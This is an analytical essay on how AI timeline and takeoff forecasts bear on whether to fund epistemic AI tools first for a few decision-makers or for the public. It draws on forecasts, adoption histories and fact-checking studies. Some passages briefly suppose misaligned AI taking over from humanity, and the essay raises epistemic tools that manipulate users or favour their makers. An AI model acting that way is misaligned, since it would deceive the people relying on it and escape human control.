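# How forecasts of AI's arrival and speed change which epistemic AI tools to build first

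## What epistemic AI tools are, and how forecasts of AI's arrival differ

Epistemic AI tools are AI systems meant to help people judge what is true, predict events or reason well. Examples include a program that checks the claims in a politician's speech and one that estimates the chance of a war next year. Interest in these tools as a cause in its own right is recent. It grew out of concern about advanced AI, in particular that governments and companies will soon face harder decisions and have less time for each. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a century of progress happening in a decade, with decisions that used to unfold over years having to be made within months. Epistemic tools would help most if they were available before those decisions arise.

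Few people build epistemic AI tools. 80,000 Hours knows of only a handful of projects and would like to see perhaps a few hundred more people in the field. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes further and argues that around 30% of the people who work on threats to humanity's survival should switch to speeding up useful AI applications, including epistemic tools. On either view, there are more candidate tools than money or labour to build them, so someone has to choose which to build first. That choice depends partly on when AI powerful enough to remake society will arrive, and partly on how fast it will improve after that. A common argument holds that an early arrival favours tools that a few leaders can use immediately, while a late one favours public systems that take years to mature.

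### Five kinds of tool

Forecasting systems, which estimate the likelihood of future events, are the furthest along of the epistemic AI tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post of November 2026, reports that the best of them equal or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. Most come from startups such as FutureSearch and Mantic, which add forecasting software to a language model; general chatbots trail them by about six months. Getting forecasts this good used to require hiring superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, which cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. But decision makers mostly want to know what would happen if they chose one option over another, and there is weaker evidence that AI can forecast this well. About a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI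 systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on plain ones. Specialists who spoke to the blog's author still placed AI below the best humans on conditional questions.

Strategic-analysis assistants help a person or small team understand a changing situation and compare their options. Forethought sketches a version that carries new information through a database and highlights where a strategy may need rethinking. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden most wants such advice on whether AI itself is becoming dangerous. He thinks most of the existential risk from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions) comes from people underestimating a risk that turns out to be real. His model for an organisation that could supply the advice is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it publishes its research in detail.

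Claim-checking tools test statements against the evidence, and reliability records track how often each source turns out to be right. Once a record covers enough claims, readers can use it to judge a source's new statements before anyone has checked them. The sources can be people or machines, and Forethought's examples include systems that grade other AI systems for truthfulness.

Tools for moral and conceptual reasoning help people think through questions that observation cannot settle. Finnveden's examples include which digital minds deserve moral consideration, and when a person should settle their views or keep deliberating. Some of the functions he proposes are fairly mundane, such as searching a person's stated beliefs for contradictions or answering an argument as a committed opponent would. These questions lack ground truth, an independent check on whether an answer is right. Finnveden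 hopes that methods that work on checkable questions will also work on uncheckable ones. They might, but nobody could confirm it directly.

Benchmarks and dated data sets let developers train and score the other four. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a dated data set is text sorted by when it appeared. For example, a developer can train a forecasting model only on text from before a certain day, ask it about the months that followed, and mark the answers at once, because the events have already happened but the model hasn't read about them. Finnveden goes further and suggests training models on all their text in chronological order, which would give them a huge amount of forecasting practice as they train. Ordinary users would never open these collections, but the collections belong on the list because, as Forethought argues, a good measure speeds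 up progress on the systems it measures. Developers try to score well on it, and automated training can run against it repeatedly.

### Timeline, takeoff and critical period

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and is best given as a spread of probabilities over years. The stated level matters as much as the year. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord picks transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation. As rough markers he suggests AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, that has left half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because people want most of their plans to come to fruition before AI reaches it, since later ones are likely to meet heavy disruption.

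Takeoff is the stretch from the automation of AI research to AI far beyond human ability. A takeoff of months is fast and one of years is slow. The timeline to the start of this stretch and the length of the stretch are separate quantities, and *AI 2027* makes a convenient example. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published this scenario in 2025. It runs from the full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI well above human level across the board) in the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, then compared their own scenario with events and found measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Were that pace to hold, they calculated, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. So the start slips by less than a year, and a takeoff of about twelve months becomes one of about eighteen. (By July they thought 75%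 nearer the mark.)

In that case slower progress moved both numbers the same way, but they can also move in opposite directions. A commenter on *q1 2026 timelines update*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expected the automation of coding slightly sooner than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did, and AI at the level of top experts slightly later. The commenter therefore expected a longer gap between the two. A reader who knew only the commenter's date for automated coding would have wrongly expected expert-level AI sooner as well.

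The critical period is the years when people make the decisions that most shape the outcome of advanced AI. It can start before the takeoff, while companies and governments are still deciding whether to slow down, and it ends when their choices no longer matter. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists this end point, the "Point of No Return", among the things people may mean by "timelines", along with the dates when some system first exists, when it affects the physical world and when everyone is dead. For toolmakers, the critical period is the one to aim for. Forethought argues that scaffolding, the software developers wrap around a model to improve its performance, can be worth building even if the next generation of models makes it useless, provided the boost comes during the critical period.

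### What the forecasts are

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed a great deal, and Ord cites an essay on the change by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines expected human-level AI in ten to twenty years, and people with long ones saw no sign of it in the next thirty, if it came this century at all. Many people with long timelines now say ten to twenty years. Within five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, of the time left until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level) fell from about fifty years to about five. By late 2026, a short timeline ends within two or three years, and a long one reaches to the late 2030s or the 2040s.

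Ord objects mainly to reducing a forecast to one year, which hides how widely its probability is spread. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027* and a prominent figure among those who expect AI early. As of March 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" peaked in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the year by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The peak comes before the median because arrival cannot come earlier than now but can come very late, which gives the distribution a long tail. Ord also divided the same forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one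 after and 24% for everything later.

Ord forecasts when AI will arrive that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that a range this wide is the right response to lasting disagreement among well-informed people, and he finds similarly wide ranges in the other forecasts he examines. In a set of leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide.

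Since then, the early end of the range has quickly moved earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. On 5 November, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

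Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" some time in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

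They estimated these dates in several ways, and the results differ by more than a year. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, and a later date when the runs also had to match a lower estimate for May.

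Most of the calculations behind this revision rely on evidence from a single company, and outsiders cannot check much of it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues wrote in haste, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not explain why their earlier model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. Forecasts from this group have also moved in both directions. Some years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. It then moved later, and now his dates have come most of the way back. 2027 could still be right, but this record is a reason to expect more revisions, in either direction, before a tool started today is finished.

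Others changed their forecasts less on the same evidence. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Ramez Naam, a sceptic, disputes the measurements themselves in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes in real work. These tasks are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and at OpenAI their length grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* would predict. At the other extreme, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster that kills very large numbers of people, or of an overthrow of the government, within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is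 increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats a forecast of an overthrow that soon as an outlier even among the people most worried about AI, who generally think extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

| Who, and where | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures team, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
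| AI Futures team, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% for 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 (Forethought) | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval 2027 to past 2050 |
| Ord, March 2026 (Forethought) | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
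| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI, cited March 2026 (Forethought) | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

The different thresholds in the middle column explain some of the spread. A Superhuman AI Researcher would come near the start of a takeoff, while Ord's threshold requires AI that is already changing the world. Someone who expects the researcher in 2028 and then a slow takeoff could consistently date Ord's threshold well into the 2030s. The early dates are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing down. But the thresholds don't explain the whole spread. Kokotajlo's top-expert AI and Ord's transformative AI are fairly close as milestones, yet in March the two men's medians for them were eight years apart.

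Even so, eight years is small compared with the width of either man's forecast. Kokotajlo's 80% interval covered more than two decades and included both Ord's and Erdil's medians. In March, a funder who trusted him completely would still have had to plan both for AI arriving the next year and for AI arriving after 2045. For those who accept them, the November revisions move a good deal of probability towards earlier dates, but later dates remain possible.

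Suppose a funder has enough money to build only one of the five tools properly, and has to plan for AI arrival dates from 2027 to the middle of the century. Which tool should the funder build first?

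## Why an early arrival favours tools that a few decision-makers can use now

A funder who accepts the AI Futures team's November forecasts should expect AI to outdo the best human researchers some time in 2027. That leaves little time to build anything, and the argument for starting with tools for a few leaders has four steps:

1. The choices that most shape the outcome of advanced AI may fall within the next few years.
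2. A tool that nobody is using by then cannot affect those choices.
3. A tool for a small group needs less time to spread than a tool for the public.
4. So tools for AI companies and governments that have a short lead time should come first.

Lead time runs from the start of work on a tool to the day when its intended users both use it and trust it.

The choices may come soon even on a modest forecast. Ord's median is 2038, but he puts a 10% chance on arrival within three years. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety researchers call it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on safety measures that developers could quickly add to today's training methods. A company can simply decide to use its own safety measures, though, while an outside toolmaker has to win over each customer. The possibility of an early arrival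 also doesn't settle the ranking of tools, which depends as well on how much good each would do if AI came later.

Decision-makers already face some of these choices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among those who backed greater caution, according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). A tool started today will be ready only after that debate has begun.

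Leaders may need a tool earlier than toolmakers expect, because they are unlikely to trust it on the day they first open it. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggests in *Project idea* (2024) giving political leaders a free version early, so that they already use it for other questions if a huge decision about AI regulation suddenly comes up. His examples of the hard questions ahead include how likely it is that a system is misaligned. A minister who has spent a year checking the tool's answers on trade or migration has some basis for believing its answer to that question.

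Even a prototype that no leader relies on can matter if it leads a company or a ministry to build something better.

### The ordering argument

In their Forethought paper *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt accept that nobody is likely to bring an important AI application forward by decades, but argue that a few months can be enough. A gain that small can let a capability that reduces a risk arrive before the capability that creates the risk, instead of after it.

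Suppose that on 1 June 2028 an AI company becomes able to hand most of its research over to AI, and its board has to vote on whether to do so. Without extra funding, a tool that could give the board a trustworthy estimate of the danger would come into use on 1 September. If a funder brings the tool forward by two months, it arrives on 1 July, too late for the vote. Bringing it forward by four months gets it to the board on 1 May, in time. Bringing it forward by twelve months would give the board more practice with it, but it would still inform only that one vote. Nearly all the value of speeding up the tool therefore comes from having it ready before 1 June.

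In reality, nobody knows the date of the vote in advance. Suppose it is equally likely to fall in any month of 2028. A tool that comes into use on 1 September is in time only if the vote falls in the last four months of the year, a 33% chance. Introducing it four months earlier raises the chance to 67%. Each month gained adds about 8 percentage points.

If the date of the vote is instead spread evenly over the ten years from 2028 to 2037, the same tool, ready on the same day, is in time with a probability of 112 in 120, or 93%. Finishing it four months earlier raises that only to 97%, so each month gained adds less than one percentage point. The benefit of a small speed-up is roughly the number of months gained multiplied by the monthly probability that the decision comes at about the time the tool does. The ordering argument is therefore strongest for people who expect the decisions to cluster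 soon, and for tools that would otherwise arrive in the middle of the cluster. If the vote comes in 2028, having a public database in early 2036 instead of late 2036 doesn't help.

The example treats the critical period as one vote. A real one would contain many decisions, and a tool would be available for a few more of them with each month gained. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, add that a speed-up can also help by compounding, when an early version helps people build later ones. A month also matters more when AI is improving quickly. In a podcast interview, Vaintrob imagined a set of tools for negotiating treaties that is due for its next improvement in a month. During very fast progress that improvement could be huge, so getting it a month early could make a huge difference.

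Speeding up a tool might also speed up the danger. If work on the board's tool also helped the company automate its research by 1 May, the tool and the vote would arrive together. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider this a real concern for tools that automate research, since the methods may spill over into AI research. For tools further from the core of AI development, they expect a very small effect, from hype that attracts investment and talent that moves away from other AI work. 80,000 Hours largely agrees, since the sums involved are tiny beside the billions companies already spend, but it worries that good forecasting systems could make AI better at planning, which it considers dangerous. It regards fact-checkers as much safer to build than strategic planning tools. That counts against the short-timeline ranking, which puts strategic tools near the top.

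### Reaching companies and governments early

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues for starting with AI companies and governments. He expects these two groups to have the best models and methods when transformative AI first appears, and therefore the best chance of building strong epistemic tools. He also most wants their decisions to be well informed. He estimates that reasonable beliefs about the risk of an AI takeover would cut that risk by more than half.

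He doesn't assume that the companies will get there unprompted, because he can as easily imagine them spending almost all their effort on technical research as steadily improving their models as forecasters and strategic analysts. He admits that this may only reflect his own ignorance. He also favours starting early because people tend to welcome a new method of finding the truth while they still assume it will support what they already believe, and may oppose it once they learn that it contradicts them.

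Finnveden's direct route is to give decision-makers a working tool. For AI companies, he suggests starting a project inside the company, or outside it in close consultation with staff, so that toolmakers learn what users need. If the companies' private models later became so good that outsiders couldn't compete, people inside would already be doing the work. He fears that working with governments would involve more friction, and guesses that it is better to improve the tools elsewhere and then offer them to officials. He holds this view weakly, and says he would be excited for someone who knows governments well to try working with them directly.

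The indirect route is to build demonstrations and benchmarks that show how good AI could soon be at these tasks, so that others invest. Finnveden thinks this is much easier. A builder finds out quickly whether a demonstration works. It doesn't matter if the next generation of models makes the method useless or a richer company overtakes the builder, because by then the demonstration has already drawn attention. It also starts a track record that later users can consult when deciding how far to trust such systems.

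He had doubts about both routes. In 2024 he thought the models might not yet be good enough to help much, or might need a lot of tedious work that would be wasted once newer models replaced them. He was also unsure that any special demonstration would persuade anyone, because leaders might judge AI by their general impression of how clever it is, or by how fast it is changing the world around them. Forecasting by skilled humans had never caught on widely, which was a bad sign, but he expected AI forecasting to catch on more easily because people already measure AI with numbers.

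Recent results have largely settled the doubt about the quality of AI forecasts, at least for plain forecasts. In early September 2026, two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and machines, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Doubt remains about conditional questions, and there is still friction in government.

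The doubt about demonstrations is harder to settle. Far more people want AI forecasts than in 2024, but that could be because AI itself has become more impressive, as Finnveden suspected. The start-up founders who spoke to The Straits Times said hedge funds are the quickest to buy when they think they can make money. A contest win may do less to persuade a minister deciding whether to regulate a new model, who can't check a forecast against profits as a hedge fund can.

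### What such tools might look like

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series begun in February 2026, describes tools that near-term AI could support. They range from systems that track where a claim came from to systems that let rival parties check that an agreement is being kept without revealing secrets. The series is meant to help people picture the technology and to encourage builders to start. The instalment closest to the needs of leaders, Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), proposes three tools for strategic awareness.

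"Ambient superforecasting" would make a good forecast as easy to get as a web search. If someone asked how good British AI will be in two years, the system would turn the question into several precise ones whose answers can be checked later. It would compare each with similar past cases, look for current information and give a probability. It would then explain how the precise questions may differ from what the person meant.

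"Scenario planning on tap" would explore the possible consequences of a decision. The user describes a situation and a proposed action, and the system picks out the main actors. Language models play these actors step by step, as in a war game, while another model acts as "game master" and judges the effects of each move. After hundreds of runs, the system reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments affected the outcome.

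The last is automated open-source intelligence, which means analysis of publicly available information. A user clicks on a news story and gets a short report on what the people in it stand to gain and what the story suggests about facts they haven't disclosed.

Forethought thinks a basic version of the first two is already within reach and that even a crude version of the third could improve on ordinary news coverage, but a leader would have very different grounds for trusting each. Developers can score forecasts as events happen, so a forecasting tool can build a record within months. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and any bias in the game master affects every run. Developers can test the scenario method on historical cases, though Forethought doesn't think this fully shows whether the scenarios reflect how the world works. This is a problem for the short-timeline argument,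 because leaders would take longest to trust the scenario tool, which deals most directly with their conditional questions.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter with experience in scenario planning argued that much of the benefit of these exercises comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future together, and that few may read the final report. Automating the process could leave leaders worse at imagining possible futures on their own. In a crisis, though, leaders may have no time for workshops and would then have to choose between an automated exercise and none.

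Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, because the tools take effort to use well and may need a lot of computing power. But it says the tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. They could help a powerful group outmanoeuvre everyone else, and the group that can pay for the most computing would get the best foresight. Finnveden similarly argues that if the tools are powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that they can check one another. So "a few decision-makers" should mean several groups with opposing interests, though serving them all is slower than serving one.

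### Who uses them now

There is some evidence that small groups adopt tools faster than the public does. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built himself a "second brain" from open-source software, according to Mint's *Singapore’s top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI*. It turns transcripts, speeches and other material into a database that he can search. The tool is closer to a personal archive than to a forecaster, but it shows that leaders can start using AI quickly when they build the tool themselves and need nobody else's approval.

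Forethought points out that a tool can be good for an organisation and still go unused, because someone inside has to risk their reputation and budget on it. Vaintrob worries that a well-made AI adviser will go unused because changing how an institution works takes so long. She says people may later wish they had started making those changes sooner.

The British government offers several examples:

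- Mantic, one of the forecasting start-ups, has worked for it, The Straits Times reports, without saying on what or for how many officials.
- IT Brief UK describes a contract that lets departments use AI software from a company called Altana to watch for risks in supply chains. It grew out of a pilot that began in 2021, with sponsorship from the Treasury and a national security investment fund.
- Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, covers scenarios about the future of AI that the Government Office for Science developed to make policy more robust. They update a set from 2023. If a takeoff lasts eighteen months, a three-year gap between updates could miss it entirely.

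None of these accounts covers how many officials use a tool, how often they use it, or whether it has ever changed a decision. The Ministry of Defence apparently doesn't keep count. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported in November on a freedom of information request, which also showed that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI output. So a ministry can start using AI quickly and still be far from having good reason to trust the results. The examples also leave out American agencies and the AI companies, which may use such tools heavily without announcing it.

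In September the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, recommended AI systems at the centre of government that would identify threats and test policies before ministers commit to them. According to The National, the institute wants AI in the basic machinery of government instead of separate tools and small experiments. It also wants secure systems for sharing data between departments. This work could easily take longer than launching a public website, even though its final users would be a handful of ministers.

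The size of a tool's audience is therefore a poor guide to its lead time. A tool spreads quickly when one person can decide to use it, as Balakrishnan did, or when it is built into something people already use. The second case also applies to the public, and Vaintrob is keen on improving the platforms people already rely on, partly because this avoids having to persuade them to adopt a new one.

### The objection that companies will build them anyway

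One objection is that the market will build these tools anyway, because AI companies are racing to make models that reason well and businesses will pay for good forecasts. 80,000 Hours accepts that work on commercially attractive tools will probably make less difference, but replies that an early project can still bring a tool's benefits forward, directly or by attracting money and building up knowledge that others use. It adds that some tools have weak commercial backing. Investors will pay for forecasts that help them trade, but there is much less money in forecasts on other subjects or in tools for moral reasoning. If people wait, the tools may arrive only after AGI, when it could be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

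80,000 Hours compares this with COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists had proven the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, yet the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The comparison shows that useful technology can go unused for years. It is a weaker guide to how much a funder could have sped up the vaccines, because nobody could design them before the virus appeared.

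Forethought roughly estimates that the speed-up may be only a few weeks or months for applications that are obviously profitable or in fashion, but could be many months or even years for those that are less profitable, harder to imagine or held up by some other obstacle. These estimates are judgements, without measured cases behind them. The size of the speed-up matters in the example where the vote is equally likely to fall in any month of 2028. Gaining two weeks adds about 4 percentage points to the chance that the board has its tool in time, while gaining eight months makes it certain.

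Charitable money could also replace money that investors would have spent. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that the market may adjust in this way, but suggest that it could take a year or two. That delay might cover the whole critical period on a short timeline, though it hardly matters on a long one. They would still direct charitable money to places where the market is weak.

By late 2026 general forecasting had become fashionable. Several start-ups sell it, hedge funds buy it, and another general forecaster would probably speed up the field by only weeks. But Vaintrob says companies neglect officials because they have little to spend on technology, and some officials cannot use existing products because of privacy or security rules. A funder could pay for a version that meets those rules and for staff to help a department learn it.

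But this neglected work is also slow, because it requires approvals, training and finding an internal champion. The funder therefore can't have both the largest speed-up and the shortest lead time. With a year or two left, the best compromise is probably to adapt a forecasting tool that already works for a few offices whose heads have asked for one, and start recording its answers now.

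## Why a later arrival favours public infrastructure and slow-maturing tools

Ord's median forecast of 2038 for transformative AI leaves about twelve years, which is enough time to build tools that do little good at first. A claim-checking site with a hundred users checks few claims and gives people little reason to trust it. With a million users and a ten-year record of right and wrong answers, it could become one of the main ways a country settles arguments about facts. If it has time to grow that much, the site can do more good than a tool built for a few leaders, even though that tool is useful sooner.

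Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecasting tool for ministers takes a year to build and then produces 10 units of benefit a year. A public reliability record produces nothing for two years and 2 units in the third. Its annual benefit then doubles each year until it reaches 32 units in the seventh, and stays there. After three years the ministers' tool has produced 20 units in total and the record 2. The record overtakes it in the seventh year, by 62 units to 60, and after ten years leads by 158 to 90.

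If help during the critical period matters most, it is better to compare how much good each tool does per year when that period begins. The record does more from the sixth year onwards. But if its yearly benefit stopped growing at 8 units, it would never catch up, so the case for public systems depends on whether their benefits grow like this, and for how long.

Public epistemic infrastructure, meaning shared systems that people rely on to judge information, takes years to mature because many people have to start using and trusting it. Tools for moral and conceptual reasoning also take years, because nobody yet knows how to tell a good one from a bad one.

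### How trust builds up, and how it can get stuck

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* explains that people adopt tools they trust, and that widely adopted tools gain trust. A claim-checking site, for example, might start with a few thousand readers, whose questions lead it to check more claims. After a year or two, events will have confirmed or refuted some of its early verdicts, so readers can see how often it was right. Newspapers might then begin to link to it, which would bring in more readers. A rival that starts five years later may be more accurate, but readers won't have five years of its verdicts to judge it by.

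Path dependence means that early events go on shaping an outcome long after they happened. In his Forethought essays, Finnveden gives several reasons to expect it in how societies work out what is true. Reputation takes so long to earn that whoever fills a niche first may gain a semi-permanent advantage. Poor judgement can also perpetuate itself. He thinks people often choose the truth when the choice is clear, but people whose methods are bad enough can't tell which new methods would be better. He also worries that some people will ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they now find reprehensible but that may be correct, and that some communities will press their members to do the same.

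Finnveden's argument that people welcome a new method before they know its conclusions also favours an early start. Someone who has publicly trusted a method may be more inclined to accept it later, when it reaches a conclusion they dislike. He describes all of this as plausible, but less solid than his case that the subject is important.

The same loop can protect a bad tool. Forethought uses the term "trust lock-in" for cases where people keep relying on an early tool that doesn't deserve their trust, because it is hard to displace. Someone with an agenda could build a tool that looks neutral but manipulates its users. Forethought thinks a more ordinary route may be more likely, in which a mediocre tool gains users before better ones exist, and commercial incentives lead its makers to design it to favour itself over its rivals in what it tells users.

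Users may stay even after they notice. Steinsson (2025), a political scientist, argues that people stay on poor platforms because setting up elsewhere is a burden, they have put effort into learning the old platform, it is hard to get everyone to move together, and they expect others to stay. All four reasons could apply to a claim checker that newspapers had built into their websites.

### How long public systems have taken

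Wikipedia opened in 2001. When the Pew Research Center first asked about it, in February 2007, 36% of American internet users looked things up there. By May 2010, 53% did, according to *Wikipedia, past and present* (Zickuhr and Rainie, 2011). So a free website that anyone could read took about nine years to reach half of American internet users.

Wikipedia also took years to deserve its readers' trust. Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, tracked the opening passages of 63 English Wikipedia articles up to 2020, all on subjects that people associate with pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. He graded each version on a five-step scale, from presenting a fringe view without criticism to stating flatly that it is wrong. Over time the articles became more critical of fringe views, and none moved the other way. The early article on homeopathy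 in effect set out what its advocates said and then what its critics said, while the first line of the 2020 version called it pseudoscientific.

Wikipedia's rule requiring a neutral point of view was in place throughout, but editors disagreed about what it meant. In 2005 and 2006 the site's elected arbitrators ruled on long disputes over climate change and pseudoscience, and mostly punished editors sympathetic to fringe views. Many editors on that side later gave up or were banned. Their opponents stayed, gained experience and influence, and won later disputes more easily. On the Croatian Wikipedia, which has the same core rules, articles came to lend credence to pseudohistory.

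Steinsson studied only contested subjects, so his results don't measure Wikipedia's accuracy in general. But they are some evidence against the fear of trust lock-in. Millions of people came to rely on Wikipedia before it deserved their trust, and it then improved because its readers could edit it and argue over its rules. The Croatian case suggests that openness alone doesn't guarantee such improvement.

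Community Notes, the correction system on the social network X, grew faster. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading and rate one another's notes. An algorithm picks out the notes that people who usually disagree find helpful, and only those appear under the post. The system began in January 2021, when X was still Twitter, as an American pilot on a separate website. According to *Beyond Community Notes* (2025), notes on posts became visible to a small group of American users in March 2022 and to users worldwide that December.

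*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found from the system's public data that fewer than 1,000 people a month wrote notes for most of those two years. The number passed 20,000 by the end of 2023 and settled at around 40,000 in the second half of 2024, about three and a half years after launch. Some of the delay was the company's choice, since the number rose sharply only when the company, by then owned by Elon Musk, opened the programme to more people and countries. Imitators were quicker. Meta announced its version in January 2025 and TikTok in April, and both had at least limited pilots running later that year. Later systems may therefore take less time than the first of their kind.

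Unlike the invented reliability record, Community Notes has not kept growing. In an updated version of their paper, with data to June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that only about 10% of notes are ever shown to ordinary users, and that this share has broadly declined since May 2024. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The notes can be very good. Medical professionals who checked 205 of them on COVID-19 judged 97% accurate. But a funder who builds a public system for the late 2030s would have to keep paying to maintain it and recruit volunteers long after launch.

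*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) describes an early decision about Community Notes that stayed in place after circumstances changed. Contributors can write a note saying that a post is accurate, but X never displays such notes. Twitter stopped assigning them a status in March 2022, after raters had often marked them as unnecessary. It later resumed rating them but did not make them eligible for display. Four years on, X's documentation still lists displaying them as a planned feature. Volunteers had nevertheless written 2,981 such notes on the doubted posts in the paper's sample.

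### The chatbot that spread in months

In March 2025 X let users call its chatbot, Grok, into any conversation by tagging it, and many people began asking it whether posts were true. By September they had asked it "is this true?" 447,083 times, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. It was the most common message Grok received. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, counted every English-language fact-check request sent to Grok or Perplexity, a rival bot on X, between February and September 2025, and found 1.67 million.

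| System | Opened | What it had reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Zickuhr and Rainie) | 2001 | 53% of American internet users | About nine years |
| Community Notes (Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues) | January 2021 | About 40,000 people writing notes each month | About three and a half years |
| Grok as a fact checker (Indicator) | March 2025 | 447,083 requests asking "is this true?" | About six months |

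The rows measure different things (readers, volunteers and requests), but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Grok needed no volunteers, and its users didn't have to visit a new site. X put it in front of people who were already arguing about whether posts were true.

The evidence on Grok's accuracy is mixed. Renault and his colleagues compared its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time, significantly less often than they agreed with one another (64.0%). Versions of Grok run through its developer interface did better. Wack and Warren cite later figures from the same team, based on 188 posts and three fact-checkers, in which Grok's agreement with the professionals (57.9%) nearly matched their agreement with one another (59.3%). But if professionals agree only about 60% of the time, agreeing with one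 of them is weak evidence of being right.

Grok also gave inconsistent answers during the Israel-Iran war, when fake footage of missile strikes was circulating, and it was weak at judging AI-generated media. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents this in a study of about 130,000 posts from June 2025.

Even so, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault's team found that AI fact checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional ones do. But when participants knew that the checker was Grok, their responses divided along party lines, which limits its ability to settle arguments between the two sides. Responses to Perplexity did not divide this way.

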